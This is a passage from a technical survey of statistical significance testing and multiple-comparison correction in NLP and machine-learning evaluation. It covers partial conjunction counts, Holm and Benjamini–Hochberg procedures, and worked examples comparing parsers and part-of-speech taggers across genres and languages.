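Many authors relied on the size of the gap instead. Marie and colleagues showed why this is risky by replacing the last sentence in the output of a strong Japanese-to-English system with a single token repeated 10,000 times. The BLEU score dropped from 25.5 to 18.7. Most translation researchers would call a gap of 6.8 points enormous, but the paired bootstrap test found no significant difference. Each virtual test set has about a 37% chance of leaving out the altered sentence, and without it the two outputs are identical.

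In a more recent survey, *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks introduced in papers at leading machine learning and NLP conferences up to 2024. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare the models' results. This figure is approximate, because two reviewers independently coded 46 of the papers and agreed only moderately across the questions. The survey also used a looser criterion than the older ones, since it accepted error bars alone.

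### How many papers correct

Dror and colleagues also checked whether authors corrected for the number of datasets. Of the 110 ACL papers with more than one dataset, 3 did. All three used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. In TACL, 4 of 19 papers made a correction.

The other direct count is from information retrieval. The blog post *Why Most Published Findings at SIGIR Are (Probably) False* (Yom-Tov, 2025) describes an informal sample of 64 papers after that year's SIGIR, a leading conference in the field. Of the 64 papers, 63 compared some measure several times. Of those 63, 25 ran significance tests, and two of those 25 (8%) corrected for multiple testing.

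| Survey | Papers | Many comparisons | Tested | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demšar, ICML 1999–2003 | 174 | nearly all | 26–53% a year, including plain averages and win counts | a few a year |
| Dror and colleagues, ACL 2017 | 180 | 110 | 63 | 3 |
| Dror and colleagues, TACL 2017 | 33 | 19 | 18 | 4 |
| Sadeqi Azer and colleagues, ACL 2018 | 439 | not counted | 73 | not counted |
| Marie and colleagues, translation 2010–2020 | 769 | not counted | at most 65% in any year | not counted |
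| Bean and colleagues, benchmarks to 2024 | 445 | not counted | 16%, including uncertainty estimates | not counted |
| Yom-Tov, SIGIR 2025 | 64 | 63 | 25 | 2 |

Information retrieval researchers at SIGIR correct for multiple comparisons about as often as NLP researchers at ACL. They did so in 2 of the 63 SIGIR papers with many comparisons (3.2%), against 2.7% of ACL papers with several datasets. The SIGIR rate rises to 8% if only papers that ran tests are counted, but that figure is not comparable with the ACL rate, which includes papers with no test to correct.

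Dror and colleagues do not report how many of the 110 papers ran a test. If testing was as common among them as in the whole sample, about 38 did, and the 3 that corrected are again 8%. In TACL, only 18 papers ran a test, so the 4 that corrected are at least 22% of those that tested. The journal's authors were more careful, though the numbers are tiny.

The blog count has limits. Yom-Tov does not explain how the 64 papers were chosen, and no second reader checked the coding. Even if the sample was random, finding corrections in two of 25 papers is compatible with a true correction rate anywhere between 1% and 26%. The count includes comparisons between systems and measures as well as datasets, which is partly why nearly every paper qualified. It cannot be used to estimate a rate for NLP or to tell whether practice has changed since 2017. Still, the count makes it very unlikely that correction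 is normal at SIGIR. If half of the papers that report tests also corrected them, a random sample of 25 would contain two or fewer such papers about once in 100,000 samples.

The post's title claims more than its count supports. Missing corrections do not make most findings false, because the share of false wins also depends on how many real improvements there are. Yom-Tov estimated that 45% of significant results would survive a Bonferroni correction, based on some papers from CHIIR, a related conference, that reported several levels of significance. The sample was small, and a result that loses significance may still be true.

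The count by Dror and colleagues is still the better one for NLP because it covers every long paper from a major conference and refers specifically to multiple datasets. However, it is nine years old, and nobody appears to have repeated it. Some researchers do correct for multiple comparisons. For example, *When Is Multilinguality a Curse?* (2023) covers 250 languages, runs only the significance tests it reports in the main text, and applies the Bonferroni correction to them.

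*Talent or Luck?* (2025), a study of bias in language models, recomputes many t-tests with two corrections. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the false discovery rate, leaves a substantial proportion of them significant. The Holm procedure, which limits the family-wise error rate, leaves fewer significant. *Analysis of Systems' Performance in Natural Language Processing Competitions* (2024) applies corrections of this kind to published results from shared tasks.

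### What recent multilingual evaluations report

Some recent benchmarks report uncertainty without testing differences. *SwiLTra-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for translating Swiss legal texts, gives standard errors for all its scores, most of which are averages over languages and tasks. Its tables print the best score in bold and underline the second best. The paper states that "outperforms" describes only the observed scores unless it explicitly reports a significant result. This avoids false claims of significance, but the bold type can still encourage readers to count wins.

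Other papers test every comparison and find them all significant. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation* (2026) compares systems on two West African languages with 10,000 test items, and every pairwise comparison has a p-value below 0.001. These results would survive a Bonferroni correction for 50 tests, since 0.05 / 50 = 0.001. With test sets this large, multiple comparisons are a minor worry, and the choice of measure matters more. The same paper warns that COMET, a widely used automatic measure of translation quality, may not track real quality in Fongbe, so a system with a significantly higher score may not translate better.

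Testing all languages together partly avoids the multiple comparisons problem. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) examines whether language models that grade texts give systematically different scores in different languages. For each grading model, it runs one analysis of variance instead of a separate test for each pair of languages. The null hypothesis is that the average score is the same in every language. Every analysis gives a p-value below 0.001, but a significant result means only that at least two languages differ, not which ones.

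Correcting for multiple comparisons does not help researchers show that there is no difference. *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* (2026) compares models' performance on a machine-translated benchmark and a human-corrected version. Wilcoxon tests for the individual models found no significant differences, and a further test across all seven models found no systematic variation between the versions. The authors conclude that translation quality did not substantially affect the models' relative performance. Correction would make this conclusion easier to reach, because a stricter threshold makes real differences harder to detect. The conclusion depends on the tests' power to detect such differences, and a confidence interval would show how large a difference the data can rule out.

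Reports on new models usually contain less statistical information than these papers. Kreutzer and colleagues write that significance testing is not yet a standard part of developing language models. They also found that most multilingual benchmarks for generated text have fewer than 500 prompts per language, so many evaluations probably have too little statistical power.

To see what testing would add, the researchers repeated a published comparison of two models, Aya Expanse 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Both models answered the same 500 prompts in 23 languages, and a third model, GPT-4o, chose the better answer. They then subtracted Qwen's share of wins from Aya's in each language. Aya's lead averaged 0.49 but ranged from −0.21 in English, where Qwen won, to 0.93 in Hebrew. A few prompts were enough to show a significant difference in Hebrew, but 300 were not enough in Chinese.

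Kreutzer and colleagues used an ordinary 95% confidence interval for each language. If the two models had been equally good in every language and the results independent across languages, there would have been a 69% chance that at least one of the 23 intervals excluded zero. A correction would hardly matter for leads as large as Aya's in Hebrew, but it could change the conclusion in languages where the models are close.

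A more serious problem was the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words. The researchers had set it to 1.0 for both models. They later noticed that this put Qwen at a disadvantage, and reran four of the languages with other settings.

| Language | Aya's lead at temperature 1.0 | At 0.75 | At 0.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | +79.0 | +54.6 | +49.4 |
| Persian | +81.2 | +42.8 | +18.4 |
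| Japanese | +42.6 | −3.3 | −10.0 |
| Portuguese | +19.0 | −15.2 | −12.0 |

The leads are in percentage points, and all are significant except the one for Japanese at 0.75. In Portuguese, each model is significantly better than the other at some setting. The tests are sound, since each p-value or interval describes the models as the researchers ran them. But a correction for 23 languages protects only against chance, not against a setting that favours one model in every language.

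### What checklists ask for

Kreutzer and colleagues recommend correcting for multiple comparisons. They say that WMT uses the Bonferroni correction, but the WMT report they cite covers the 2022 quality estimation task, in which programs predict how good a translation is. The 2025 WMT report on ranking translation systems mentions no correction.

Their paper ends with a checklist for multilingual evaluations. Its part on statistics has three questions, which ask about:

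- significance tests for all the languages in the evaluation
- an estimate of statistical power
- the variance that comes from randomness in the models' answers

None of them asks about correction, although testing every language makes it more necessary.

The conference checklists have the same gap. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, asks authors whether they report error bars or "other appropriate information about the statistical significance of the experiments". Its guidelines, reprinted in *SLAM* (2026), say authors should answer yes if they give error bars, confidence intervals or significance tests for at least the experiments that support their main claims. Authors should also explain how they calculated the error bars and what variation these represent. The guidelines do not mention the number of comparisons. *Lost in the Request* (2026), a study of programs that handle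 email, justifies its answer by naming its tests and noting that it reports confidence intervals and p-values, which is all the question requires.

The ACL introduced its own checklist in the early 2020s. The original version asked for descriptive statistics such as error bars, and whether a score was a maximum, an average or the result of a single run. It did not ask about correction for multiple comparisons either. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026) examines how 1,603 papers from 2018 to 2025 reported human annotation. A similar survey of significance tests could replace the figures from 2017.

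The NeurIPS guidelines also accept error bars of one standard error, although they prefer two. Suppose a paper compares two equally good methods on 11 independent datasets and reports one method's lead over the other on each, with a one-standard-error bar. If readers count a win wherever the whole bar is above zero, the chance of a false win is about 16% on each dataset and 85% on at least one of the 11. The authors could still truthfully answer yes to the checklist question about error bars.

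## Counting the datasets on which a method is better

In 2008 the statisticians Yoav Benjamini and Ruth Heller published a general procedure for assessing how many of several studies contain the same effect. It suits fields such as brain imaging and genetics, where researchers ask this question. Dror and colleagues brought it to NLP in their 2017 article. With datasets in place of studies, the procedure gives a lower limit on the number of datasets on which one method is truly better than another.

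### At least one, at least u, or all

Let N be the number of datasets and k the true, unknown number on which the new method is better. A researcher could try to establish any of three claims.

| Claim | Null hypothesis |
|---|---|
| The new method is better on at least one dataset | k = 0 |
| It is better on at least u datasets | k < u |
| It is better on all N datasets | k < N |

The claim that a method is better on at least one dataset is weak, because a single dataset can establish it. *Admissibility in partial conjunction testing* (Wang and Owen, 2015) compares two sets of five p-values. The first has one p-value of 10^−200 and four between 0.4 and 0.7, and the second has five between 10^−10 and 10^−6. The usual ways of combining p-values rank the first set as stronger evidence, although four of its five p-values give no evidence of an effect. In NLP, a formatting error in one test set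 could produce a pattern like the first.

Requiring a method to be better on all datasets is often too demanding, because the test rejects the null hypothesis only if the largest p-value is at or below 0.05. If a method is truly better on seven independent datasets and each test has 80% power, all seven results will be significant only 21% of the time. With 23 datasets, the figure is 0.6%.

The partial conjunction test checks whether a method is better on at least u of N datasets. With u = 1 it tests whether the method is better on at least one dataset, and with u = N whether it is better on all of them.

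### Why the test drops the smallest p-values

To test whether the new method is better on at least u datasets, the researcher sorts the p-values, discards the u − 1 smallest and combines the N − u + 1 that remain. The smallest are discarded because the method may be better on as many as u − 1 datasets even if the null hypothesis is true. The p-values on those datasets can be arbitrarily small without being evidence of an improvement on one more dataset.

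Wang and Owen note that a method is better on at least u of N datasets exactly when every group of N − u + 1 datasets contains at least one on which it is better. For example, with seven datasets and u = 5, a method that is better on at least five fails on at most two, so any three datasets include at least one on which it is better. The researcher therefore has to rule out, for each of the 35 possible groups of three, that the method is better on none of the three datasets. If the same formula combines the p-values in every group, and smaller p-values never raise the result, the group with the three largest p-values has the largest combined p-value, so testing that group is enough.

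The same argument shows that the test is valid. If the method is better on fewer than five datasets, at least one group of three contains no improvement, and that group's combined p-value is at or below 0.05 at most 5% of the time. The test uses the highest combined p-value of any group, so it cannot reject more often than that. The 35 groups need no correction for multiple comparisons, because the test supports the claim only if all of them pass.

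### The Bonferroni and Fisher formulas

Dror and colleagues recommend two ways of combining the remaining p-values. Here p(1) is the smallest p-value, p(2) is the next, and so on up to p(N).

Bonferroni: p^(u/N) = (N − u + 1) × p(u)

Fisher: p^(u/N) = P(χ² ≥ −2 × [ln p(u) + ln p(u+1) + … + ln p(N)]), where χ² has 2(N − u + 1) degrees of freedom

The Bonferroni formula multiplies the smallest of the remaining p-values by the number that remain. It is valid whatever the dependence between the datasets.

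Fisher's formula adds −2 ln p over all the remaining p-values. If the two methods are equally good on each of these datasets and the datasets are independent, the sum follows a chi-squared distribution with 2 degrees of freedom per dataset. Small p-values make the sum large, and the formula gives the probability of a sum at least that large if there were no improvement on any of the remaining datasets. It requires independent datasets and can produce far too many false claims when they are dependent. Dror and colleagues treat datasets as independent if they share no samples and none is a transformation of another.

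### From a test to a count

The researcher rarely has a particular u in mind. The estimated count, written k̂, comes from testing u = 1, u = 2 and so on until a combined p-value exceeds α. It is the largest u reached without a failure, and zero if the first test fails. The guarantee is:

P(k̂ > k) ≤ α

With α = 0.05, the researcher can report with 95% confidence that the new method is better on at least k̂ of the N datasets.

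The procedure runs up to N tests but, unlike the naive count, needs no correction for them. Heller (2011) gives a short proof in *Discussion of "Multiple Testing for Exploratory Research"*. Suppose the new method is truly better on three datasets. To report four or more, the procedure has to pass the test for u = 4. The null hypothesis of that test is true, so a valid test passes with a probability of at most 5%. The tests for higher values of u add no further risk, because the procedure reaches them only after that error. The same reasoning holds for any value of k.

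Stopping at the first failure can greatly reduce the count. Suppose a tagger obtains a p-value of 0.04 on each of seven languages. The Bonferroni value at u = 1 is 7 × 0.04 = 0.28, so the count is zero. At u = 7 the value is only 0.04, so a researcher who had planned a single test of "all seven" could have claimed all seven.

In their preprint, Dror and colleagues check the guarantee in the simulation with 100 independent domains and no real improvement. They report that Fisher's count was above zero in 2.1% of runs. The exact probability is 5%, because the count is above zero whenever the test for u = 1 rejects. A count of two or more has a probability of about 2%, so the reported 2.1%, like the simulation's other two figures, probably leaves out the runs with a count of one.

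### Two parsers on seven genres

Dror and colleagues applied the method to results that Choi, Tetreault and Stent published in 2015 for several English parsers. Two of these parsers, Mate and Redshift, had similar scores. The test data covered seven genres, including telephone conversations and "pivot text", which consists of Bible passages. Each score is the percentage of words for which the parser found the right head, whether or not it labelled the relation correctly.

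| Genre | Mate | Redshift | Difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News magazines | 91.92 | 90.90 | +1.02 | 0.0046 |
| Newswire | 91.68 | 90.99 | +0.69 | 0.0376 |
| Web text | 89.89 | 89.31 | +0.58 | 0.0823 |
| Telephone conversations | 89.87 | 88.99 | +0.88 | 0.0912 |
| Pivot text | 96.64 | 96.22 | +0.42 | 0.0969 |
| Broadcast conversations | 90.73 | 90.19 | +0.54 | 0.0979 |
| Broadcast news | 90.82 | 90.46 | +0.36 | 0.1662 |

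Mate leads on every genre, but only two of these leads are significant at the 0.05 level, so the naive count is 2. The partial conjunction tests give these results.

| u | p-values combined | Bonferroni | Fisher's sum | Degrees of freedom | Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | **0.032** | 40.0 | 14 | **0.0003** |
| 2 | 6 | 0.23 | 29.3 | 12 | **0.0036** |
| 3 | 5 | 0.41 | 22.7 | 10 | **0.012** |
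| 4 | 4 | 0.36 | 17.7 | 8 | **0.024** |
| 5 | 3 | 0.29 | 12.9 | 6 | **0.045** |
| 6 | 2 | 0.20 | 8.2 | 4 | 0.083 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.17 | 3.6 | 2 | 0.17 |

The Bonferroni count is 1, because the test passes at u = 1 (7 × 0.0046 = 0.032) and fails at u = 2 (6 × 0.0376 = 0.23).

Fisher's count is 5. At u = 5, the researcher discards the four smallest p-values and keeps 0.0969, 0.0979 and 0.1662. Their natural logarithms add up to −6.45, and multiplying by −2 gives 12.9. The probability that a chi-squared variable with 6 degrees of freedom is at least 12.9 is about 0.045, so the test passes. At u = 6, only 0.0979 and 0.1662 remain. Their logarithms add up to −4.12, which gives 8.24 with 4 degrees of freedom and a probability of about 0.083, so the procedure stops.

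Fisher's count of 5 would drop to 4 at a slightly stricter significance level of 0.04, and to 2 at 0.01. It also depends heavily on the weakest genre. If Mate had done worse than Redshift on broadcast news, with a p-value of 0.90, the count would fall to 3 even with the other six p-values unchanged.

The count is only as reliable as the p-values used to compute it. Dror and colleagues computed theirs using a paired bootstrap with a "bootstrap size of 500" on test sets of 280 to 2,327 sentences. A bootstrap normally draws as many sentences as the real test set contains. If each virtual test set instead had 500 sentences, the p-values are too high for genres with more than 500 sentences and too low for genres with fewer.

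### Why Fisher's count can exceed the naive count

The p-values 0.0969, 0.0979 and 0.1662 are each weak evidence, but three such results together would be unusual if Mate were no better on any of those genres. Fisher's test measures how unusual they are together, while the naive count treats a p-value of 0.09 the same as one of 0.9. The tagger with a p-value of 0.08 on each of seven independent languages has a naive count of zero but a Fisher count of six.

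The Bonferroni count cannot exceed the naive count. It reaches u only if (N − u + 1) × p(u) ≤ 0.05, and then at least u of the p-values are at or below 0.05.

Fisher's method supports the claim that Mate is better on at least five of the seven genres, but it does not identify them. Naming the five genres with the smallest p-values would include pivot text, at 0.0969, and leave out broadcast conversations, at 0.0979. That difference is too small to justify accepting one improvement and not the other, and Dror and colleagues warn that Fisher's method does not limit the risk of error in such a list.

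Choosing a subset of datasets after seeing the results causes a similar problem. Heller notes that a researcher can apply the method to any subset chosen in advance, such as the four written genres. If the researcher picks the subset because its results look good, the calculation has to account for that selection, and the valid lower limit may be smaller.

### Is the naive count always too high?

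The naive count looks too optimistic in the simulations with no real improvement, but Dror and colleagues call it too conservative for Mate and Redshift. It was also too low on average in the earlier example with 40 real improvements among 100 datasets. If the new method is better on k of N datasets and equal on the rest, and each test detects a real improvement with probability q, the naive count averages qk + 0.05(N − k). With 80% power, this average is below k whenever the new method is better on more than a fifth of the datasets. With 50% power, the threshold falls to one in eleven.

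The naive count can still be too high in a single experiment, and nothing limits the probability of that. The partial conjunction count is a lower bound with a limited probability of exceeding the true number, but it tends to be too low.

Dror and colleagues present a second case as one in which the naive count is too low, but their conclusion is inconsistent with their own data. They compared two part-of-speech taggers, MIMICK and CHAR→TAG, on 23 languages, using p-values from MIMICK's developers. The naive count was 11, Bonferroni gave 6 and Fisher gave 16, and they concluded that MIMICK was better on at least 16 languages. In the preprint's table, however, MIMICK has the higher accuracy on only 13 of the 23. Of the 11 languages with significant differences, CHAR→TAG is ahead on seven, including Tamil and Basque.

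The p-values therefore measure how strongly the taggers differ, whichever one is ahead. A test of whether MIMICK is better should instead give a p-value close to 1 where MIMICK clearly lost. The table doesn't show whether the published values are one-sided in favour of the leading tagger or two-sided, but either kind can be converted if the tests favour the same tagger as the accuracies. Bonferroni then gives a count of 3 for MIMICK in both cases, while Fisher gives 3 if the published values are one-sided and 4 if they are two-sided. The naive count of MIMICK's significant wins is 4 if the values are one-sided and 7 if they are two-sided, because halving two-sided values brings Arabic, Swedish and Kazakh below 0.05.

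In the other direction, the Bonferroni method gives a count of at least three languages on which CHAR→TAG is better. Reporting only the number of languages on which MIMICK is better would omit this result. *Simultaneous directional inference* (2023) presents a method for such cases that gives lower limits on both the number of positive effects and the number of zero or negative effects. Both limits hold together with 95% confidence.

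### Improvements from statistics

Statisticians have mostly tried to make partial conjunction tests less conservative. Liang, Zhang and Janson (2022), in *Powerful Partial Conjunction Hypothesis Testing via Conditioning*, explain that the standard tests allow for the worst case, in which the method is better on exactly u − 1 datasets and the evidence there is infinitely strong. In any other case covered by the null hypothesis, the tests reject less often than they could. For example, with two datasets and u = 2, the test rejects only if both p-values are at or below 0.05. When the method is better on neither dataset, this happens only 0.25% of the time, a twentieth of the permitted rate. This conservatism also makes small but real improvements hard to detect.

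Liang and colleagues solve this by taking some of the sorted results as given and calculating how unusual the others are in light of them. The resulting p-values are almost uniform when the null hypothesis is true, and in simulations the test matched or beat the standard ones, with the largest gains for weak effects. The test assumes independent test statistics that are approximately normally distributed. Weak effects on several datasets are common in NLP, so this test is probably the most relevant improvement for comparing two methods.

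The count also depends on the formula used to combine p-values. Wang and Owen consider tests in which lowering a p-value never weakens the conclusion. They prove that tests of Benjamini and Heller's type, together with a generalized version, are the only ones that no other such test can beat everywhere. The generalized version can give larger test sets more weight. For Mate and Redshift, Simes's formula, which is also common, gives a count of 1. Stouffer's formula, which adds normal scores, gives 5 without weights and narrowly misses 6, with a combined p-value of 0.055. Heller warns that the guarantee may no longer hold if researchers choose the formula after looking at the data.

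Other methods test thousands of partial conjunction hypotheses at once, such as one for each gene. AdaFilter, from *Detecting Multiple Replicating Signals using Adaptive Filtering Procedures* (2016), first removes genes unlikely to show an effect in even u − 1 studies, so that the correction for multiple testing covers fewer genes. *Uniformly Improved Adaptive Filtering Procedures for Replicability Testing with FWER Control* (Tran, 2026) improves AdaFilter by replacing the Bonferroni formula with 1 − (1 − p(u))^(N − u + 1). The new p-value is never larger, but it can be only slightly smaller. For Mate and Redshift, it is 0.032 at u = 1 and 0.21 at u = 2, so the count is still 1.

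With only two methods to compare, there is a single partial conjunction hypothesis and nothing to filter. Filtering could help in a shared task with 20 systems, which has 190 pairs to compare, but AdaFilter's guarantee assumes that all the p-values are independent, and the p-values of these pairs are not. *Multiple Testing of Partial Conjunction Hypotheses for Assessing Replicability Across Dependent Studies* (Dey, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) proposes a filtering method for studies that share samples. *Partial Conjunction Analysis in Neuroimaging* (Dey, Vesely and Dickhaus, 2025) compared three methods on brain-imaging problems and found that the best choice depended on how widely an effect had to replicate.

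### Uptake in NLP

Dror and colleagues made the method easy to use. Their code, *replicability-analysis-NLP*, takes a list of p-values and a significance level and returns both counts, along with the datasets that the Holm procedure identifies. Even so, NLP papers that report a partial conjunction count are hard to find.

Some papers cite the 2017 article for a simpler method, the plain Bonferroni correction. *CogniVal* (2019) evaluates word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers, by how well they predict data such as brain activity. It tests each combination of embedding and data source against a random baseline, applies the correction, and reports the share of significant results. *CogniFNN* (2020) does the same with a significance level of 0.01. The number of results that remain significant after a plain Bonferroni correction is a valid lower limit on the number of real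 effects. It is never higher than the Bonferroni partial conjunction count and can be lower. Fisher's count can be higher or lower than this number. With one p-value of 0.005 and six of 0.9, one result remains significant after the Bonferroni correction, while Fisher's count is zero.

More recent papers also use standard corrections. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) compares two training methods on 21 combinations of model and dataset and finds p-values below 0.0001 on all of them. It applies a Bonferroni correction to support the claim that the improvement holds on every combination. The partial conjunction test needs no correction for that claim, because with u = N it requires only that the largest p-value be at most 0.05.

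*ProactBench* (2026) tests 36 correlations between benchmark scores across 16 models. Without correction, 33 are significant, and 26 remain after the Holm procedure. The number of results that survive Holm always equals the Bonferroni partial conjunction count, so the paper in effect reports that at least 26 of the correlations are real. Fisher's count could add information, but it requires independent tests, and correlations computed from the same 16 models are not independent.

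## Naming the datasets on which a method is better

A lower limit on the number of improvements does not help someone who needs a tagger for one particular language. To name the languages on which a method is better, a researcher has to accept or reject each result separately, using a stricter rule than p ≤ 0.05. Statisticians have proposed several such rules, and the 23-language comparison of MIMICK and CHAR→TAG shows how they differ.

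Pinter, Guthrie and Eisenstein introduced MIMICK in *Mimicking Word Embeddings using Subword RNNs* (2017). Taggers often start from pretrained word embeddings and usually assign the same embedding to every word that lacks one. MIMICK instead predicts an embedding from the word's spelling. CHAR→TAG adds a network that processes each word character by character and is trained jointly with the tagger, which triples the training time. Dror and colleagues used the results from small training sets of about 5,000 words.

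The table lists the 11 p-values at or below 0.05 with the thresholds of two procedures. Bold marks the thresholds that each p-value meets.

| Rank | Language | p-value | Holm threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chinese | 0 (rounded) | **0.0022** | **0.0022** |
| 2 | Basque | 0.0000000004 | **0.0023** | **0.0043** |
| 3 | Hungarian | 0.00000001 | **0.0024** | **0.0065** |
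| 4 | Czech | 0.00003 | **0.0025** | **0.0087** |
| 5 | Tamil | 0.0001 | **0.0026** | **0.0109** |
| 6 | Indonesian | 0.0008 | **0.0028** | **0.0130** |
| 7 | Russian | 0.0081 | 0.0029 | **0.0152** |
| 8 | Greek | 0.0104 | 0.0031 | **0.0174** |
| 9 | English | 0.0208 | 0.0033 | 0.0196 |
| 10 | Hindi | 0.0288 | 0.0036 | 0.0217 |
| 11 | Vietnamese | 0.0359 | 0.0038 | 0.0239 |

### Limiting the chance of any false win

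With the Bonferroni correction, the threshold for every language is 0.05 / 23 = 0.0022, and six languages pass. Each false win then has a probability of at most 0.05 / 23. The probability of at least one false win is no more than the sum of these 23 probabilities, so the family-wise error rate is at most 0.05.

This argument holds however the datasets depend on one another. Demšar repeats Salzberg's remark that the Bonferroni correction is weak because it assumes independence, but the correction makes no such assumption. If the datasets are independent, a researcher can use the Šidák correction instead, which raises the threshold only from 0.00217 to 1 − 0.95^(1/23), or 0.00223.

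The Bonferroni correction reduces statistical power. Suppose a one-sided test at the 0.05 level has 80% power to detect a certain improvement, and its test statistic is normally distributed. The Bonferroni threshold lowers that power to 51% with 7 datasets, 36% with 23, and 21% with 100. Restoring 80% power with 23 datasets would require test sets about 2.2 times as large.

The Holm procedure recovers some of this power:

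1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 0.05 / 23, the next with 0.05 / 22, and so on, each time dividing by the number of datasets not yet accepted.
3. Stop at the first p-value above its threshold, and declare wins on all the datasets before it.

Indonesian, in sixth place, passes because its p-value of 0.0008 is below 0.05 / 18 = 0.0028. Russian fails because its p-value of 0.0081 is above 0.05 / 17 = 0.0029, so the procedure stops with six languages identified. At an overall level of 0.01, Indonesian would fail too, leaving five.

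The thresholds can loosen without raising the chance of a false win above 5%. Suppose the new method is not better on m of the datasets. Until the first false win, the procedure has accepted only real improvements, so all m of these datasets remain and the threshold is at most 0.05 / m. A false win therefore requires at least one of their m p-values to be at or below 0.05 / m, which happens at most 5% of the time.

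Like the Bonferroni correction, the Holm procedure is valid however the p-values depend on each other, and it always identifies at least as many datasets. Here it identifies the same six languages because no p-value falls between 0.0022 and 0.0029. The two methods give different results in an example from Demšar, who compares three tuned versions of a decision-tree program with the original and gets p-values of 0.016, 0.019 and 0.607. Only the first is below the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0167. Under the Holm procedure, the second is also significant because it is compared with 0.025.

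Hochberg's procedure uses Holm's thresholds but starts with the largest p-value. It compares that one with 0.05, the next largest with 0.025, and so on until one passes, then counts the method as better on that dataset and on all those with smaller p-values. In the tagger comparison, 17 languages fail before Indonesian passes, so the result is the same six languages.

The two procedures can also give opposite results. The earlier tagger has a p-value of 0.04 on each of seven languages. Holm's procedure finds it better on none of them, while Hochberg's finds it better on all seven because the largest p-value is below 0.05.

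Hochberg's procedure gains its extra power by assuming that the datasets are independent or have certain kinds of positive dependence, in which test results tend to err in the same direction. With two datasets and the least favourable dependence, the family-wise error rate can reach 7.5%. Hommel's procedure is harder to compute, has a similar restriction and identifies the same six languages. Demšar cites a report that these refinements usually make little difference in practice and sees no great advantage in Hommel's method over Holm's.

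### Limiting the share of false wins

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the false discovery rate instead. The researcher compares the i-th smallest p-value with i × 0.05 / N and finds the largest p-value that is at or below its threshold. The researcher then concludes that the method is better on that dataset and on every dataset with a smaller p-value, including any whose p-values are above their own thresholds.

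The reasoning behind the thresholds is that accepting every p-value up to a cut-off t should produce at most about N × t false wins by chance. Accepting the first eight languages means a cut-off of 0.0104, so at most about 23 × 0.0104 = 0.24 false wins, or 3% of the eight. Adding English as the ninth raises the cut-off to 0.0208, which allows about 0.48 false wins, or 5.3% of the nine. This is just over the 5% limit, so the procedure names only eight languages, adding Russian and Greek to Holm's six.

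The difference between Holm and Benjamini–Hochberg can be larger. Dror and colleagues also compared two programs that classify product reviews as positive or negative, in 12 combinations of training and test domain. Ten p-values were at or below 0.05. Holm keeps six of them, while Benjamini–Hochberg would keep all ten, because the tenth-smallest p-value, 0.0268, is below its threshold of 0.0417.

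However, each of those 12 combinations shares its test reviews with two others. The usual guarantee for Benjamini–Hochberg covers independent tests and some forms of positive dependence. Benjamini and Yekutieli's version allows any dependence, but it divides every threshold by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N, which is about 3.7 for 23 datasets. This version identifies six datasets in the review comparison and six in the tagger comparison, so it has no advantage over Holm.

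The guarantee also applies to the list as a whole, not to each entry. Someone who needs a Greek tagger cannot assume that the Greek result has only a 5% chance of being false. The Greek result has the largest p-value on the list, so it is more doubtful than the average entry.

The list can also grow when a researcher adds easy datasets. If the researcher added two languages on which the taggers differ overwhelmingly, English would move to rank 11 of 25, its threshold would rise to 0.022 and it would pass. Under the Holm procedure, the decision on Russian would not change, because its threshold would still be 0.05 / 17.

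How people will use the list is a good basis for choosing between Benjamini–Hochberg and Holm. Benjamini–Hochberg suits a search for languages to examine more closely, where one false lead in twenty does little harm. Holm is safer when a paper will state each result as a finding. Demšar considers false discovery rate methods such as Benjamini–Hochberg less suitable for comparing learning algorithms because the researcher has to decide what rate is acceptable. This objection is weak because a limit on the family-wise error rate requires the same kind of decision.

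### Which tagger won?

The mismatch between p-values and accuracies distorts the list of languages as well as the count for MIMICK. Dror and colleagues write in their preprint that Holm identifies the six languages as ones where MIMICK outperforms CHAR→TAG, but the accuracies contradict this.

| Language | MIMICK | CHAR→TAG | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | **85.69** | 81.84 | +3.85 |
| Basque | 84.44 | **86.01** | −1.57 |
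| Hungarian | **88.93** | 85.83 | +3.10 |
| Czech | **90.81** | 90.17 | +0.64 |
| Tamil | 81.55 | **84.97** | −3.42 |
| Indonesian | 89.34 | **89.81** | −0.47 |

MIMICK is less accurate than CHAR→TAG on three of the six languages. Pinter and colleagues published the same accuracies, so a copying error or swapped columns does not explain the contradiction. The eight Benjamini–Hochberg languages also split evenly, since the procedure adds Russian, where MIMICK is more accurate, and Greek, where CHAR→TAG is. Only the naive count includes English, Hindi and Vietnamese. CHAR→TAG is more accurate on all three, so it leads on seven of the 11 languages in that count.

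The accuracies are computed over words, while the Wilcoxon tests behind the p-values compare the taggers' accuracy sentence by sentence. A tagger could do better on most sentences and still make more errors in total if it did badly on a few long ones. The leader might therefore differ between the two measures where the gap in word accuracy is tiny, as in Hindi (0.15 points), but this is very unlikely in Tamil, where CHAR→TAG leads by more than three points.

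The error probably arose because the test does not match the hypotheses. Dror and colleagues' null hypothesis is "MIMICK is no better", which calls for a one-sided test. But they describe the Wilcoxon test as testing whether the differences are symmetric around zero, so a large lead for either tagger gives a small p-value. As the blog Replication Index explains, researchers who get a two-sided p-value below 0.05 infer that the true effect has the same direction as the observed one. They therefore have to check the direction in the scores. The program that Dror and colleagues released does not receive the scores, so it cannot detect the problem.

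The published p-values may be one-sided. None of the 23 is above 0.5, even though several gaps between the taggers are tiny. Two-sided p-values for nearly equal taggers should often be above 0.5, while one-sided p-values in favour of the leading tagger rarely should be. If they are one-sided, the researchers chose each test's direction after seeing the result and need to double the p-values. Benjamini–Hochberg then selects six languages instead of eight, because the p-value for Russian rises to 0.0162 and the one for Greek to 0.0208. The six languages selected by Holm pass either way.

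Those six results are therefore solid evidence of a difference, and only the interpretation has to change. With a 5% limit on the chance of any false claim in either direction, the data support two lists:

- MIMICK is better on Chinese, Hungarian and Czech.
- CHAR→TAG is better on Basque, Tamil and Indonesian.

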